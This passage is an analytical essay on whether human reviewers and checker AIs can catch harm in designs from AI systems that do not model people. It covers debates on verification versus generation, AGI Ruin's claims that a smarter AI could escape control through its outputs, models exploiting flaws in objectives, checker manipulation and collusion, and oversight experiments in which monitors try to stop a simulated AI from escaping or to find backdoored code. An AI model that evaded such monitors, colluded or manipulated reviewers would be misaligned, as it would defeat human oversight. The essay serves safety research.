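A chip whose layout nobody understands is still easier to test than a drug. Engineers can run it through millions of operations in a day and at many temperatures without hurting anyone. Copies of a chip are also much more alike than patients are, although Thompson's circuit worked less well after he moved it to another part of the same chip. Measurement is the weakest condition, because engineers may not think to test for a harm outside the specification.

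A small release of a self-copying organism can become a large one. Suppose a design system produces a bacterium that eats oil spills, and its numbers double every day. A single cell could have more than a billion descendants after 30 days. The city could test the bacterium in a sealed tank, but the tank won't contain every species it would meet in a river. The bacterium can also mutate as it spreads, so a test of the original doesn't fully cover its descendants. Designers could keep a release small by making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that people have to supply, as long as it doesn't evolve to survive without that nutrient.

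A one-time plan is hard to test because the only way to try it in full is to carry it out. A city planning a tunnel under its old town can test the soil and simulate the digging, but it can't dig for a month to see whether the buildings crack. It also can't run a trial that shows how the tunnel, the new stations and rising rents will together affect residents.

There is also no placebo group, because there is no identical old town without the railway. If some residents leave after the line opens, the city may not learn whether the plan drove them out. It could look at similar districts elsewhere, but a highly unusual plan may have no close comparison. Reviewers would have to judge most of the plan's effects on people before digging starts, using the plan itself and simulations that include only the effects someone thought to put in.

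## Whether checking for harm is easier than designing

People can often judge designs they couldn't have produced. For example, a passenger who couldn't design a brake can still tell whether the train stopped. If harm can be judged the same way, the people who review an AI system's tunnel plans for a city don't need to be as good at planning tunnels as the system is, as long as they can recognize a tunnel that would hurt someone.

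AI researchers have argued for years about whether "verification is easier than generation". Most of them wanted to know whether people could safely delegate research to AI systems, so their examples are mainly about judging whether work is good. Only some of their arguments apply to judging whether it is harmful.

### Answers that are quick to check

Part of the intuition that checking is easier than designing comes from computer science. Suppose the city wants a bus route that visits each of 30 stops exactly once, using only certain roads. Anyone can check a proposed route in a few minutes by confirming that every stop appears once and that a permitted road joins each stop to the next. Finding a route can be much harder. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about eight quadrillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods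 can handle 30 stops, but no known method stays fast on every map as the number of stops grows.

The question of whether a suitable route exists belongs to a class called *NP*. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short *certificate*, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Here the certificate is the route itself. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

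NP requires certificates only for "yes". If the map has no suitable route, there may be no short way to prove it.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that NP is a misleading source for the intuition that checking is easier than generating, because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program can just print one word and stop. But no program can correctly determine whether every possible program halts.

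No checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

Some programs are still easy to check. One commenter pointed out that a program that has no loops and can't call itself always halts. Christiano replied to Wentworth that someone who delegates work doesn't have to deal with every possible program. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back.

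Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Christiano thought checking was still easier than making the pile oneself, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to delegate.

Makers can also supply evidence with their work. Another commenter's counterexample was a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anyone with a computer can make one by multiplying two large primes, but recognising one seems to require factoring it, which can be extremely hard. But if the maker supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm almost at once that the number qualifies.

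Wentworth thought this was too optimistic because it left out adversaries. A checker has to work on every input, and someone may be choosing inputs to fool it. The reviewer then won't send the bad program back, because it will look fine to her.

A human-blind system is a much weaker adversary than one that models people, because it can't exploit the reviewer's mistakes unless developers train it on her verdicts. But she still has to judge whatever it produces, and a powerful search may produce things unlike anything she has seen.

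### Making something harmless is easy

As in the halting example, producing something harmless can be much easier than checking for harm. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky notes that a sponge would satisfy anyone who merely wants an object that does nothing dangerous. Deciding whether an arbitrary new compound is harmless, however, can take decades.

The city wants designs that are useful as well as harmless, and a human engineer has an advantage when she designs something herself rather than reviewing it. She can make a pipe sealant by sticking to ingredients that have been in water pipes for fifty years, but when she reviews someone else's sealant, she has to judge whatever is in it.

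Many websites don't let users enter HTML, the language of web pages, because it is difficult to check that a piece of HTML is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that can't express most of the dangerous things HTML can. A city could likewise limit its system to a list of familiar ingredients, which would give the system no information about how people think. The city would lose every sealant that needs a new ingredient, and it would still have to consider whether familiar ones react badly together.

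Without a restriction like this, sending a design back is less useful than Christiano's example suggests. A programmer usually knows why her program halts, so she can rewrite it to make the reason obvious. A human-blind system can't explain why its design is harmless, because it wasn't searching for a harmless one. It can provide another calculation if the reviewer can't tell how hot a brake will get, but if she can't tell whether patients will sleep through a noise, it can only return a different timetable, which may leave her with the same doubt.

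The reviewer can also only reject designs she doubts. A commenter on another of Wentworth's posts divided hard-to-check outputs into those that leave the reviewer unsure, which she can refuse, and those that she is sure about but has misjudged. Refusing the doubtful ones wouldn't have stopped CFCs, because the chemists who tested them had good reasons to be confident.

### Refrigerators, chairs and outsourced software

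In that later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that if he picked a random object in his home, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. He would have missed it when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for. Other buyers miss such flaws too, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

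Some readers thought the examples showed the opposite. They could tell that a water bottle didn't leak and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, although they couldn't have made either one. A commenter who shared Christiano's view objected that Wentworth had confused "checking is easier than making" with "checking is easy". To this commenter, hidden flaws in a refrigerator mattered only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

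A harm filter needs checking that is accurate enough for the harm a mistake could do, and comparing the difficulty of checking with that of designing can't establish this. The comparison is reasonable for someone who needs a refrigerator and must either design one or check someone else's. But a city that can't invent a safer pipe sealant doesn't have to use a new one, because it can leave the old one in its pipes. If inventing the new sealant would take people ten years and checking it properly would take two years, a reviewer with two hours still couldn't check it properly.

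Wentworth's most relevant example is a chair. Anyone can sit in one and find out whether it holds them up. But he described working at a desk where the chair and screen made him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusted without thinking, felt sore much later, and had to investigate to find the cause. The harm was harder to check than the chair's function because it was delayed and hard to trace to the chair.

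He made a similar argument about software. If a contractor sends him a large program, he can't easily verify that it does what he wants or that it has no security holes. In the discussion of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, added that his uncle, who was in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple app to track customers, and the app was a mess. A commenter replied that people can see that an app is slow and buggy without knowing how to code. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to code to recognise a competent developer before hiring one.

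Another commenter in that discussion listed things that were hard to engineer but easy to evaluate, including the iPhone, the Apollo 11 mission and the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. The commenter argued that non-experts can successfully commission work like this if they can easily recognise success, offer a convincing reward for it, and find people capable of doing the work.

People found out whether most of these products worked by using them. They could confirm that Apollo 11 would return its crew safely only after it had done so, but a harm filter has to work before a product is used. The vaccines are a better precedent because they were tested before general use, but this took staged trials on thousands of volunteers, which a reviewer could not do at a desk.

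### Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out

Checking gets easier if another person or model has already found the problem. Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). If a language model writes a large program, people are bad at finding all the bugs. But if a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, a person can run that input to check.

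Leike thought that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. For instance, sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He accepted that cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In *Alignment MVP*, he wrote that in his own field he found it a lot easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one.

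Leike also had some experimental evidence. His team asked people to evaluate summaries, some of which contained deliberate flaws. People found more flaws when they were shown critiques written by a language model, though Leike described the effect as still rather subtle. The models were several generations older than today's, so current ones may well help more.

Christiano relied on the same principle in his argument with Wentworth. He thought secure software is hard to check because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere, so the defender has to search all of it. But once someone correctly points out the flaw, confirming it is usually quite easy. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs that look harmless but secretly do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone explained them.

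Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that were hard to confirm even after an explanation, so not having seen any was weak evidence that none existed. Christiano replied that researchers could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they could also settle any dispute by carrying out the attack.

Disputes about harm are harder to settle by demonstration, because the demonstration would hurt someone. Nobody could confirm Rowland and Molina's warning about CFCs by reading their paper and examining a refrigerator. Governments took 13 years to agree on controls, partly because of politics and partly because it was difficult to measure what was happening in the upper atmosphere.

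Leike's principle works well for many other harms. A reviewer who has read 200 pages about a railway may not have thought about a nearby hospital. If a nurse asks her what the patients will hear at three in the morning, she can find the answer in a minute. An AI system that doesn't model people can't ask that question, so it has to come from another person or from a separate AI system that does.

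A reader of Wentworth's post raised a more serious difficulty. An AI system can keep pointing out problems, and people can keep fixing them, for a long time without anyone having a reason to believe that no problems remain.

A reviewer can be very likely to notice that a design is harmful but very unlikely to find all of its harms. Suppose a station design has five separate harms, and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one. The chance that she notices at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance that she notices all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

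If the designers fix what she finds and she starts again with fresh eyes, the chance that she has found all five harms after k rounds is

P(all found) = (1 − 0.5ᵏ)⁵

The chance reaches 24% after two rounds and 96% after seven, assuming that the fixes don't create new harms and that she could eventually notice each harm. If she doesn't know that a material in the ceiling is dangerous, the chance stays at zero however many rounds she completes.

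### One effect against all effects

The same imbalance appears in the definitions of "harmful" and "harmless".

- An output is harmful if at least one of its effects hurts someone.
- An output is harmless if none of its effects hurts anyone.

A single bad effect, with evidence that the output causes it, is enough to prove that the output is harmful, just as one suitable bus route is enough to prove that such a route exists. Harmlessness is a claim about every possibility, like the claim that no suitable route exists. One commenter on Wentworth's halting post made this comparison about plans, saying that showing someone a plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden dangerous message, even when there is none.

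| Claim about a new pipe sealant | What would establish it |
| --- | --- |
| It stops leaks | A few sealed pipes that hold water under pressure |
| It hurts people | One kind of injury that the sealant demonstrably causes |
| It hurts nobody | Knowledge of every effect on everyone it reaches, for as long as it lasts |

The claim that the sealant works also covers many pipes and many years, but the city can replace a pipe that leaks. The city also chose what to measure for that claim, whereas nobody chose the ways the sealant might hurt people.

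The comparison with computer science probably makes harmlessness look easier to establish than it is. With enough time, a computer could rule out every route because the bus stops are all on the map, but nobody has a list of all the effects of a sealant. A commenter made a similar point about Wentworth's refrigerator. Choosing the best refrigerator for a person is hard because nobody can write down exactly what the computer should calculate, not because it requires too much computing.

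Some claims about harm do have short proofs that are easy to check. If every part of a toy is too big to fit in a child's mouth, no child can choke on a whole part, and a reviewer can check the sizes with a ruler. This measurement rules out a whole class of harms, including cases nobody has imagined. But it doesn't cover pieces that break off or show whether the paint is poisonous.

Reviewers can look for more certificates of this kind. For example, while a sealed tank stays closed, it rules out most ways for the chemical inside to reach people. These certificates work best for outputs that are kept away from people, but most useful designs eventually have to come near people.

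### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof can establish a claim about every case. Suppose the city's system designs a signalling program and supplies a proof that two trains never occupy the same section of track. A computer can check each step of the proof, and the conclusion then covers every sequence of signals, including ones no tester would try. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than any number of simulated journeys.

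However, the conclusion holds only for the proof's mathematical description of the railway. That description might include the track layout, the maximum length of a train and the assumption that a sensor detects every train. If wet leaves stop a real sensor from detecting a train, two trains can collide even though the proof contains no mistake. In a discussion of *Constructability*, a proposal for building AI systems out of plainly written code, a participant warned that proofs are often unreliable for this reason, and that a proof provides assurance only when its model is very detailed and extremely close to reality.

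Even with a perfect description of the railway, the proof would still cover only the property that people specified. The signalling proof can't show that the trains don't wake anyone. Planners can add a noise limit and ask for a proof that the timetable respects it, but someone has to think of noise first. Wentworth doubted that specifying properties and asking for proofs saves much work even for ordinary software, since writing a formal statement of exactly what a program should do can take as long as writing the program.

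The city wants to specify that the design hurts nobody. Part of this requirement is physical, and a system that does not model people can work with limits on poisons or on the force of a closing door. But physical facts alone don't determine what counts as a harm. A person may accept a cut from a surgeon and object to the same cut from an attacker. A concert that one person paid to hear may ruin a neighbor's night. A complete definition of harm would have to describe what people want, fear and consent to, which is the model of people that the designers left out.

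Designers might write that definition anyway and keep it in a separate checker. The design system still wouldn't model people, but the designers would need a correct formal theory of human welfare, which nobody has. Wentworth imagined an AI system that gives him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He couldn't verify it, even if a computer confirmed every step, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell which assumptions about them are correct.

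People also make mistakes with much simpler specifications. For example, reviewers have approved formal statements of published mathematical theorems that didn't match the originals. A mistake in a specification of harm would be harder to find, since there is no original text to compare it with.

Proof is therefore most useful for a harm that people have identified and can describe in physical terms. A proof that trains never share a section of track is worth having because collisions kill people, which everyone agrees is bad. It also gives reviewers more time to think about the hospital.

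### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky has made the strongest case that human review can't make powerful AI safe. His *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and several concern inspecting its outputs.

Point 28 is that an AI more capable than people in some field will consider options they don't, so they can't foresee everything it might do. Point 29 is that the consequences of its outputs depend on the real world, which is enormous and which people only partly understand. He concluded from this that people can't inspect the outputs to tell whether those consequences will be good.

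Point 30 concerns a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry out such an act, an AI that can must be using facts they don't have, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything its plan would do. Yudkowsky added that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He concluded that people can't establish that a pivotal output is safe to use by checking it.

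He wasn't writing specifically about human-blind systems. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that a much smarter AI could probably escape control just by producing outputs that people look at, especially if it had learned from large amounts of internet text instead of somehow not knowing where its code and training came from. That leaves some room for ignorance to help. But points 29 and 30 don't depend on deception, so they apply equally to a system that has no information about its reviewers.

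Christiano responded to the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but thought the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that experience in research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field.

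#### Whether the world is too complex to inspect

Point 29 is true if reviewers have to foresee every consequence, but people can't do that for human designs either. Nobody traced all the effects of the first railways before building them. Review will therefore always be incomplete, and the city still has to decide how much risk it can accept.

Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about whether checking is easier than designing in their discussion of the halting example. Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He thought delegation to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem, as with fraud.

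A meaningful chance of being caught reduces fraud partly because people fear prison, but an AI system that does not model people isn't deterred by review. When a reviewer catches a poisonous sealant, she prevents the harm from that sealant, but the next one is just as likely to be poisonous unless developers change the system. If she catches 70% of harmful designs, the other 30% reach people. A city might tolerate that for luggage brackets that occasionally pinch fingers, but not for anything that could poison its water supply.

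#### Whether new knowledge defeats review

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of unknown facts with an air conditioner. People shown the design in the thirteenth century wouldn't have understood why cold air came out, because the machine uses physical laws they hadn't discovered.

They could have switched it on and felt the cold, though. This is roughly Christiano's position. When a reader asked for examples, he answered that verifying that a computer chip is good is much easier than building one, particularly if the reviewer can run experiments on it. He also thought that physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it. An AI system can include with its plan a new fact that the plan depends on, and people can then test that fact.

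The air conditioner is also a case where this reply fails. Many air conditioners used CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Thirteenth-century reviewers could have confirmed in an afternoon that the machine cooled a room, but they had no way to discover the danger to the ozone layer, which twentieth-century reviewers with modern chemistry also missed.

Wentworth objected to Christiano's examples, arguing that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, which takes expertise. Another critic mentioned Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. They missed it even though checking is supposed to be easiest in mathematics and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. But once Heawood had pointed out the mistake, mathematicians could confirm it, as Leike's principle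 predicts.

Christiano was also optimistic because it seemed to him much harder to build a chip that people would mistakenly think was useful than to build a useful one. He granted that someone could try, but building a useful chip is the easiest way to pass a thorough test of usefulness.

This reasoning fails for harm. A sealant that slowly poisons people can still stop leaks, and it may do so better than a harmless one, because a search that ignores toxicity has more ingredients to choose from. A dangerous design can therefore pass every test of its function, and making it takes no extra effort or skill at deception. Most of Christiano's examples are about whether something works, so they provide weaker support for human review of harm.

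#### Whether checkable outputs are too weak to matter

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a very high standard for what matters. His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He said he doesn't recommend this and uses it to indicate how much power would be necessary. A new drug or a better railway doesn't come close to that standard, but people would still want both.

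Christiano disliked the concept of a pivotal act. He had in mind contributions such as research on AI alignment, which might add up to a large improvement in safety without any single dramatic step. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people should be most optimistic about the parts of this research they can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and that those parts might then help with the rest.

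That answer is less useful for a human-blind system. If Hubinger is right that such a system can't help with alignment research, it can't supply the checkable output that Christiano considered most important. It might still help with purely mathematical parts of the research.

Mathematics is also the clearest exception to Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with checkable outputs must be weaker than people. Computers can confirm proofs that no person was able to find, as they have for some of OpenAI's recent manuscripts. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that confirming a theorem isn't the same as understanding its effects. A checker could confirm a fast method for factoring large numbers without showing how the method would affect encryption.

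The argument in *AGI Ruin* is strongest for a plan that is new, large and impossible to reverse. Suppose the system proposes to cool the planet by spreading a new kind of particle through the upper atmosphere. Engineers could check that the particles reflect sunlight, and a computer could check a proof about how they move in a simplified model of the atmosphere. But if the model leaves out the monsoon rains that farmers depend on, neither check would reveal what the particles do to them. Reviewers could reject the plan because they can't check it, as Christiano recommends, but would then lose whatever good it might have done.

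## Whether human review keeps up as capability grows

If reviewers reject every plan they can't check, they will reject more plans as AI systems get better at designing things. A city that wants to use those plans needs its reviewers to get better at checking them as the system improves.

### A formula for harmful releases

Suppose a system produces N designs, and a share h of them would hurt people if used. Reviewers judge a share r of the designs and approve a share m of the harmful ones they judge. If the city also uses the designs nobody has reviewed, the average number of harmful designs it releases is

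N × h × (r × m + 1 − r)

If it holds the unreviewed designs back, the number is

N × h × r × m

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 designs and 0.1% of them, or ten, would hurt people. If reviewers judge all 10,000 and miss 10% of the harmful ones, one gets through. If more computing power raises output to 80,000 designs and the harm rate stays the same, eighty would hurt people. To still let only one through, reviewers could miss no more than 1.25% of the harmful designs.

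Going from 10,000 to 80,000 takes three doublings, and the miss rate has to halve with each one. After ten doublings, it would have to be below 0.01%. The radiologists described earlier missed 12% of cancers even when half the cases they reviewed were cancers.

This also assumes that reviewers still judge every design, which would take eight times as many hours. If they can judge only 10,000 of the 80,000 and the city uses the rest unread, it releases about 71 harmful designs. Reviewers who never made a mistake would lower that only to 70. If the city holds back the unread designs, it still releases one harmful design, but it gets no more use out of the system than before.

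### How capability changes each term

Output is the term most likely to grow, while the harm rate could rise or fall. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger models exploited flaws in their objectives that smaller models did not, which suggests that the harm rate may rise. But a system with a better model of physics will design fewer brakes that overheat. If the harm rate fell to 0.0125% as output rose to 80,000 designs, the system would produce ten harmful designs, the same number as before. Reviewers might then miss more of the ten, since people tend to overlook what they rarely see.

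The share of output that people review falls as output grows unless the city hires more reviewers, and it can fall even if the city has enough of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on oversight of AI research, defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. It distinguishes the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, because organizations may skip oversight to save money or time. A city with enough reviewers could likewise skip reviews when a contractor is waiting.

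The miss rate probably rises as designs become larger and less familiar. Better tools could lower it, and most proposals for keeping up rely on them.

The formula counts a luggage bracket that pinches fingers the same as a sealant that poisons the water supply. The city has to multiply the number of harmful releases by their average severity to get the total harm. A more capable system may raise severity because people adopt its designs more widely. If each design reaches a hundred times as many people, one harmful release does roughly a hundred times as much damage, and the miss rate would have to fall by another factor of a hundred to compensate.

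### A second AI system that models people

A *human-aware checker* is an AI system that models people and helps reviewers look for harm in designs from a system that does not model people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes one way to build its main component, a service that predicts what people approve and disapprove of. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services that each do a bounded task, and this would be one of them. It could learn from news, fiction, court records and other accounts of people reacting to events. Volunteers could then try to fool it with difficult cases, which would become further training data.

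Drexler pointed out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. A model of approval can therefore assess consequences that someone has predicted, but it may miss any that no one predicted.

A checker that models people suits a human-blind designer rather well. If the designer predicts 70 decibels at a certain wall, the checker can use its map and its model of people to predict that the patients behind the wall will object. This spares the reviewer much of the work of translating physical effects into human ones. But the checker couldn't have warned anyone about chlorofluorocarbons in 1928, because nobody had predicted their effect on the ozone layer.

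Drexler also suggested using models of people's concerns to focus scarce human attention. He expected a model to be better at predicting whether people would care about something than whether they would approve. An AI system could refer a decision to people when the model predicts that they would care but can't confidently predict their verdict. It would then refer a new lock for the train doors, but not a slightly thicker luggage bracket.

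Suppose a checker flags 95% of harmful designs and 10% of harmless ones. Reviewers can still judge 10,000 designs. They approve 10% of the harmful designs they judge and all of the harmless ones.

| What the city does with 80,000 designs | Designs released | Harmful designs among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews 10,000 and releases the rest unread | About 80,000 | 71 |
| Reviews 10,000 and holds back the rest | About 10,000 | 1 |
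| Reviews the 8,000 or so that the checker flags and releases the rest | About 80,000 | 12 |
| Rejects everything the checker flags and releases the rest | About 72,000 | 4 |

The checker makes a large difference, but human review of the designs it flags makes the city less safe than automatic rejection would, because reviewers can only change the outcome by approving a design. They approve about 8,000 harmless designs and about eight harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the designs are.

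Neither use of the checker reduces the city's harmful releases back to one. To do that with automatic rejection, the checker would have to miss no more than 1.25% of harmful designs.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to oversee AI agents while they act, with formal guarantees. It draws partly on *conformal* methods, which use past cases to limit how often a system will be wrong in future. In a simple version, the city collects 79 designs it knows to be harmful and has the checker score each one for danger. It then flags any new design that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 79. If a new harmful design comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 80, so the chance that it scores lowest and goes unflagged is 1 in 80, or 1.25%.

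If one of the 79 designs in the collection looks almost harmless, the guarantee will require a threshold so low that the checker flags nearly everything. The guarantee also doesn't cover a design whose harm is unlike any in the collection, and a system that people value for its inventions is especially likely to produce such a design.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed an AI system with no goals of its own that could serve as this kind of checker. Their *Scientist AI* would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. As a guardrail for AI agents that might pursue dangerous goals, it would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives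 the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The city could ask the same questions about a pipe sealant.

Scientist AI would learn to explain human behavior, including deception, but its developers would not train it to imitate or please people.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that such a predictor would be safe. The first part of the design concerns how its data record claims. If a manufacturer writes that a sealant is safe, the data record only that the manufacturer wrote this. The predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the sealant is safe. It can explain the manufacturer's claim by the sealant's safety or by the manufacturer's wish to sell it.

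The second part is a restriction on training called *consequence-invariance*. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. If a warning leads the city to cancel a project, the cancellation doesn't affect the score of the predictor that produced it. Developers may add the cancellation to the data for a later version, but only as one more fact to explain.

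The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a sealant raises a resident's chance of liver disease from 1% to 2%. The odds roughly double, which raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the sealant. It would also block one that raised the chance from one in a million to two in a million, because the odds double there too. The city would therefore want different thresholds for different harms.

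The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The researchers group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favors some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

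Bengio and colleagues argued that R is tiny because a harmful scheme would need many wrong predictions that fit together. For example, a predictor might have to consistently underestimate the danger of a chemical, a delivery and a building permit. They argued that C is small because nothing in training rewards causing harm. Neither claim follows from the theorem. Their paper gives requirements for sorting the data but not a finished method.

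The theorem protects people from a checker that misleads them, but most of the harms in the city's designs could happen without one. The argument covers harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, and a single mistake is enough to approve a poisonous sealant. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and leaves open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. An honest predictor with all the chemistry known in 1928 would probably have approved chlorofluorocarbons.

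### Keeping the checker out of the search

Drexler's own plan for AI design services uses knowledge of people in the design process. A computer would generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against objectives and constraints, including unstated ones. It would use models of human disapproval to help rule out options with bad side effects. He didn't think safety required systems to be ignorant of people. Machine translation, for example, benefits from broad knowledge of the human world but remains a narrow task.

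Consulting the checker about every candidate during the search would undo the main benefit of keeping a designer human-blind. Suppose the checker misses 5% of harmful candidates. If it reviews only the finished design, it will stop a harmful one 95% of the time. But if it scores every candidate during the search, and the harmful candidates do best on everything else, the search will select the best of the 5% that pass, and the checker will never stop the final design. This can happen even if the designer never receives any facts about psychology, because the scores are enough to guide the search.

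If the designer and the checker stay separate, the city has to discard many designs, because the designer keeps producing ones that the checker rejects. People can still turn some of those rejections into physical limits, such as a maximum noise level at night.

Keeping the checker separate also makes it easier to test on its own, replace or supplement with others. Drexler listed conditions that make it hard for AI systems to collude, such as having many systems with different histories and objectives, any one of which can expose the collusion. A human-blind designer is poorly suited to collusion, as long as its developers also keep it from modelling other AI systems, a restriction Yudkowsky proposed for his behaviorist genie.

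### Shared errors

A checker is most useful if it catches the harmful designs that people miss. If reviewers could read all 80,000 designs and missed 10% of the harmful ones, eight would get past them. The checker would have to catch seven of those eight to bring the city back to one. A checker that catches seven out of eight harmful designs overall would be good enough only if its mistakes were unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes.

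They probably would be related. The checker learns about people largely from what people have written, so it is likely to miss harms that nobody has written about. If four of the eight designs have effects that science hasn't discovered, even the best possible checker would miss those four.

The checker can also share the designer's mistakes. If it reads only the designer's list of predicted effects, it can't flag an effect that the list leaves out. It would do better with its own physical model, built from different data. *AI Safety* describes supplementing Scientist AI's assessments with "heterogeneous and partially independent controls". A physical test, such as running hot water through a sealed pipe for a month, is much more independent of the designer than a second computer model.

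Reviewers may also copy the checker's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies people's tendency to favor what they already believe as a challenge for this kind of oversight. A reviewer who sees that the checker has passed a design may read it less carefully, which would raise her miss rate. The city could have her record her verdict before seeing the checker's, but this wouldn't save her any time.

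### Whether manipulation returns through the checker

The city withheld information about people from its designer, partly so that the designer couldn't manipulate them. The checker has that information and communicates with the reviewers, so some of the risk of manipulation returns.

Developers can reduce it by choosing what to reward. Drexler considered an AI adviser whose advice is meant to produce good results. Its expected success depends on

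P(client accepts the advice) × (value of the result if the client accepts)

If developers reward the whole product, the adviser can score higher by making its advice more persuasive without improving it. Rewarding only the second factor removes that incentive. For a checker, this means scoring each warning on whether its prediction of harm was accurate, not on whether the reviewer heeded it. Consequence-invariance also rules out rewarding a checker for being heeded.

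Drexler warned that competition could still favor manipulative systems. Cities choosing among several checkers may prefer one that gives charming explanations and rarely delays a project.

The city can also limit the checker to sending the reviewer a probability and a pointer to one line in the list of effects. This leaves little room for the large amount of information that made AI systems persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it also gives the reviewer less help with understanding the design.

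The damage a manipulative checker could do depends on its role. If people read every design and the checker can only add objections, it might distract them or talk them out of good designs, but it can't release anything. If it decides which designs people read, it can release a harmful one by not flagging it. With 80,000 designs, it would have about 80 harmful ones to choose from. The city is therefore most exposed to a manipulative checker when there are too many designs for people to read, which is also when it most needs a checker.

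This is still safer than giving one system both jobs. The designer never receives messages from the checker, so the checker can't request a particular poison and is limited to whatever the designer happens to produce.

### How well weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. Language models played games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini", and the researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H,

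P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 1 in 11 chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then estimated how each model's rating in a game depended on its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

| Game | The Guard's task | What changed as models became more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
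| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one secret enemy among them | Detection improved faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two arguing models is right | Judges improved and debaters stayed about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Attackers improved faster than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improved and the escaping AI stayed about level | 9.4% |

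The figure for Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

The percentages are estimates from fitted curves for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds in each game. Even so, success generally fell as the gap widened, including in the three games where extra ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini.

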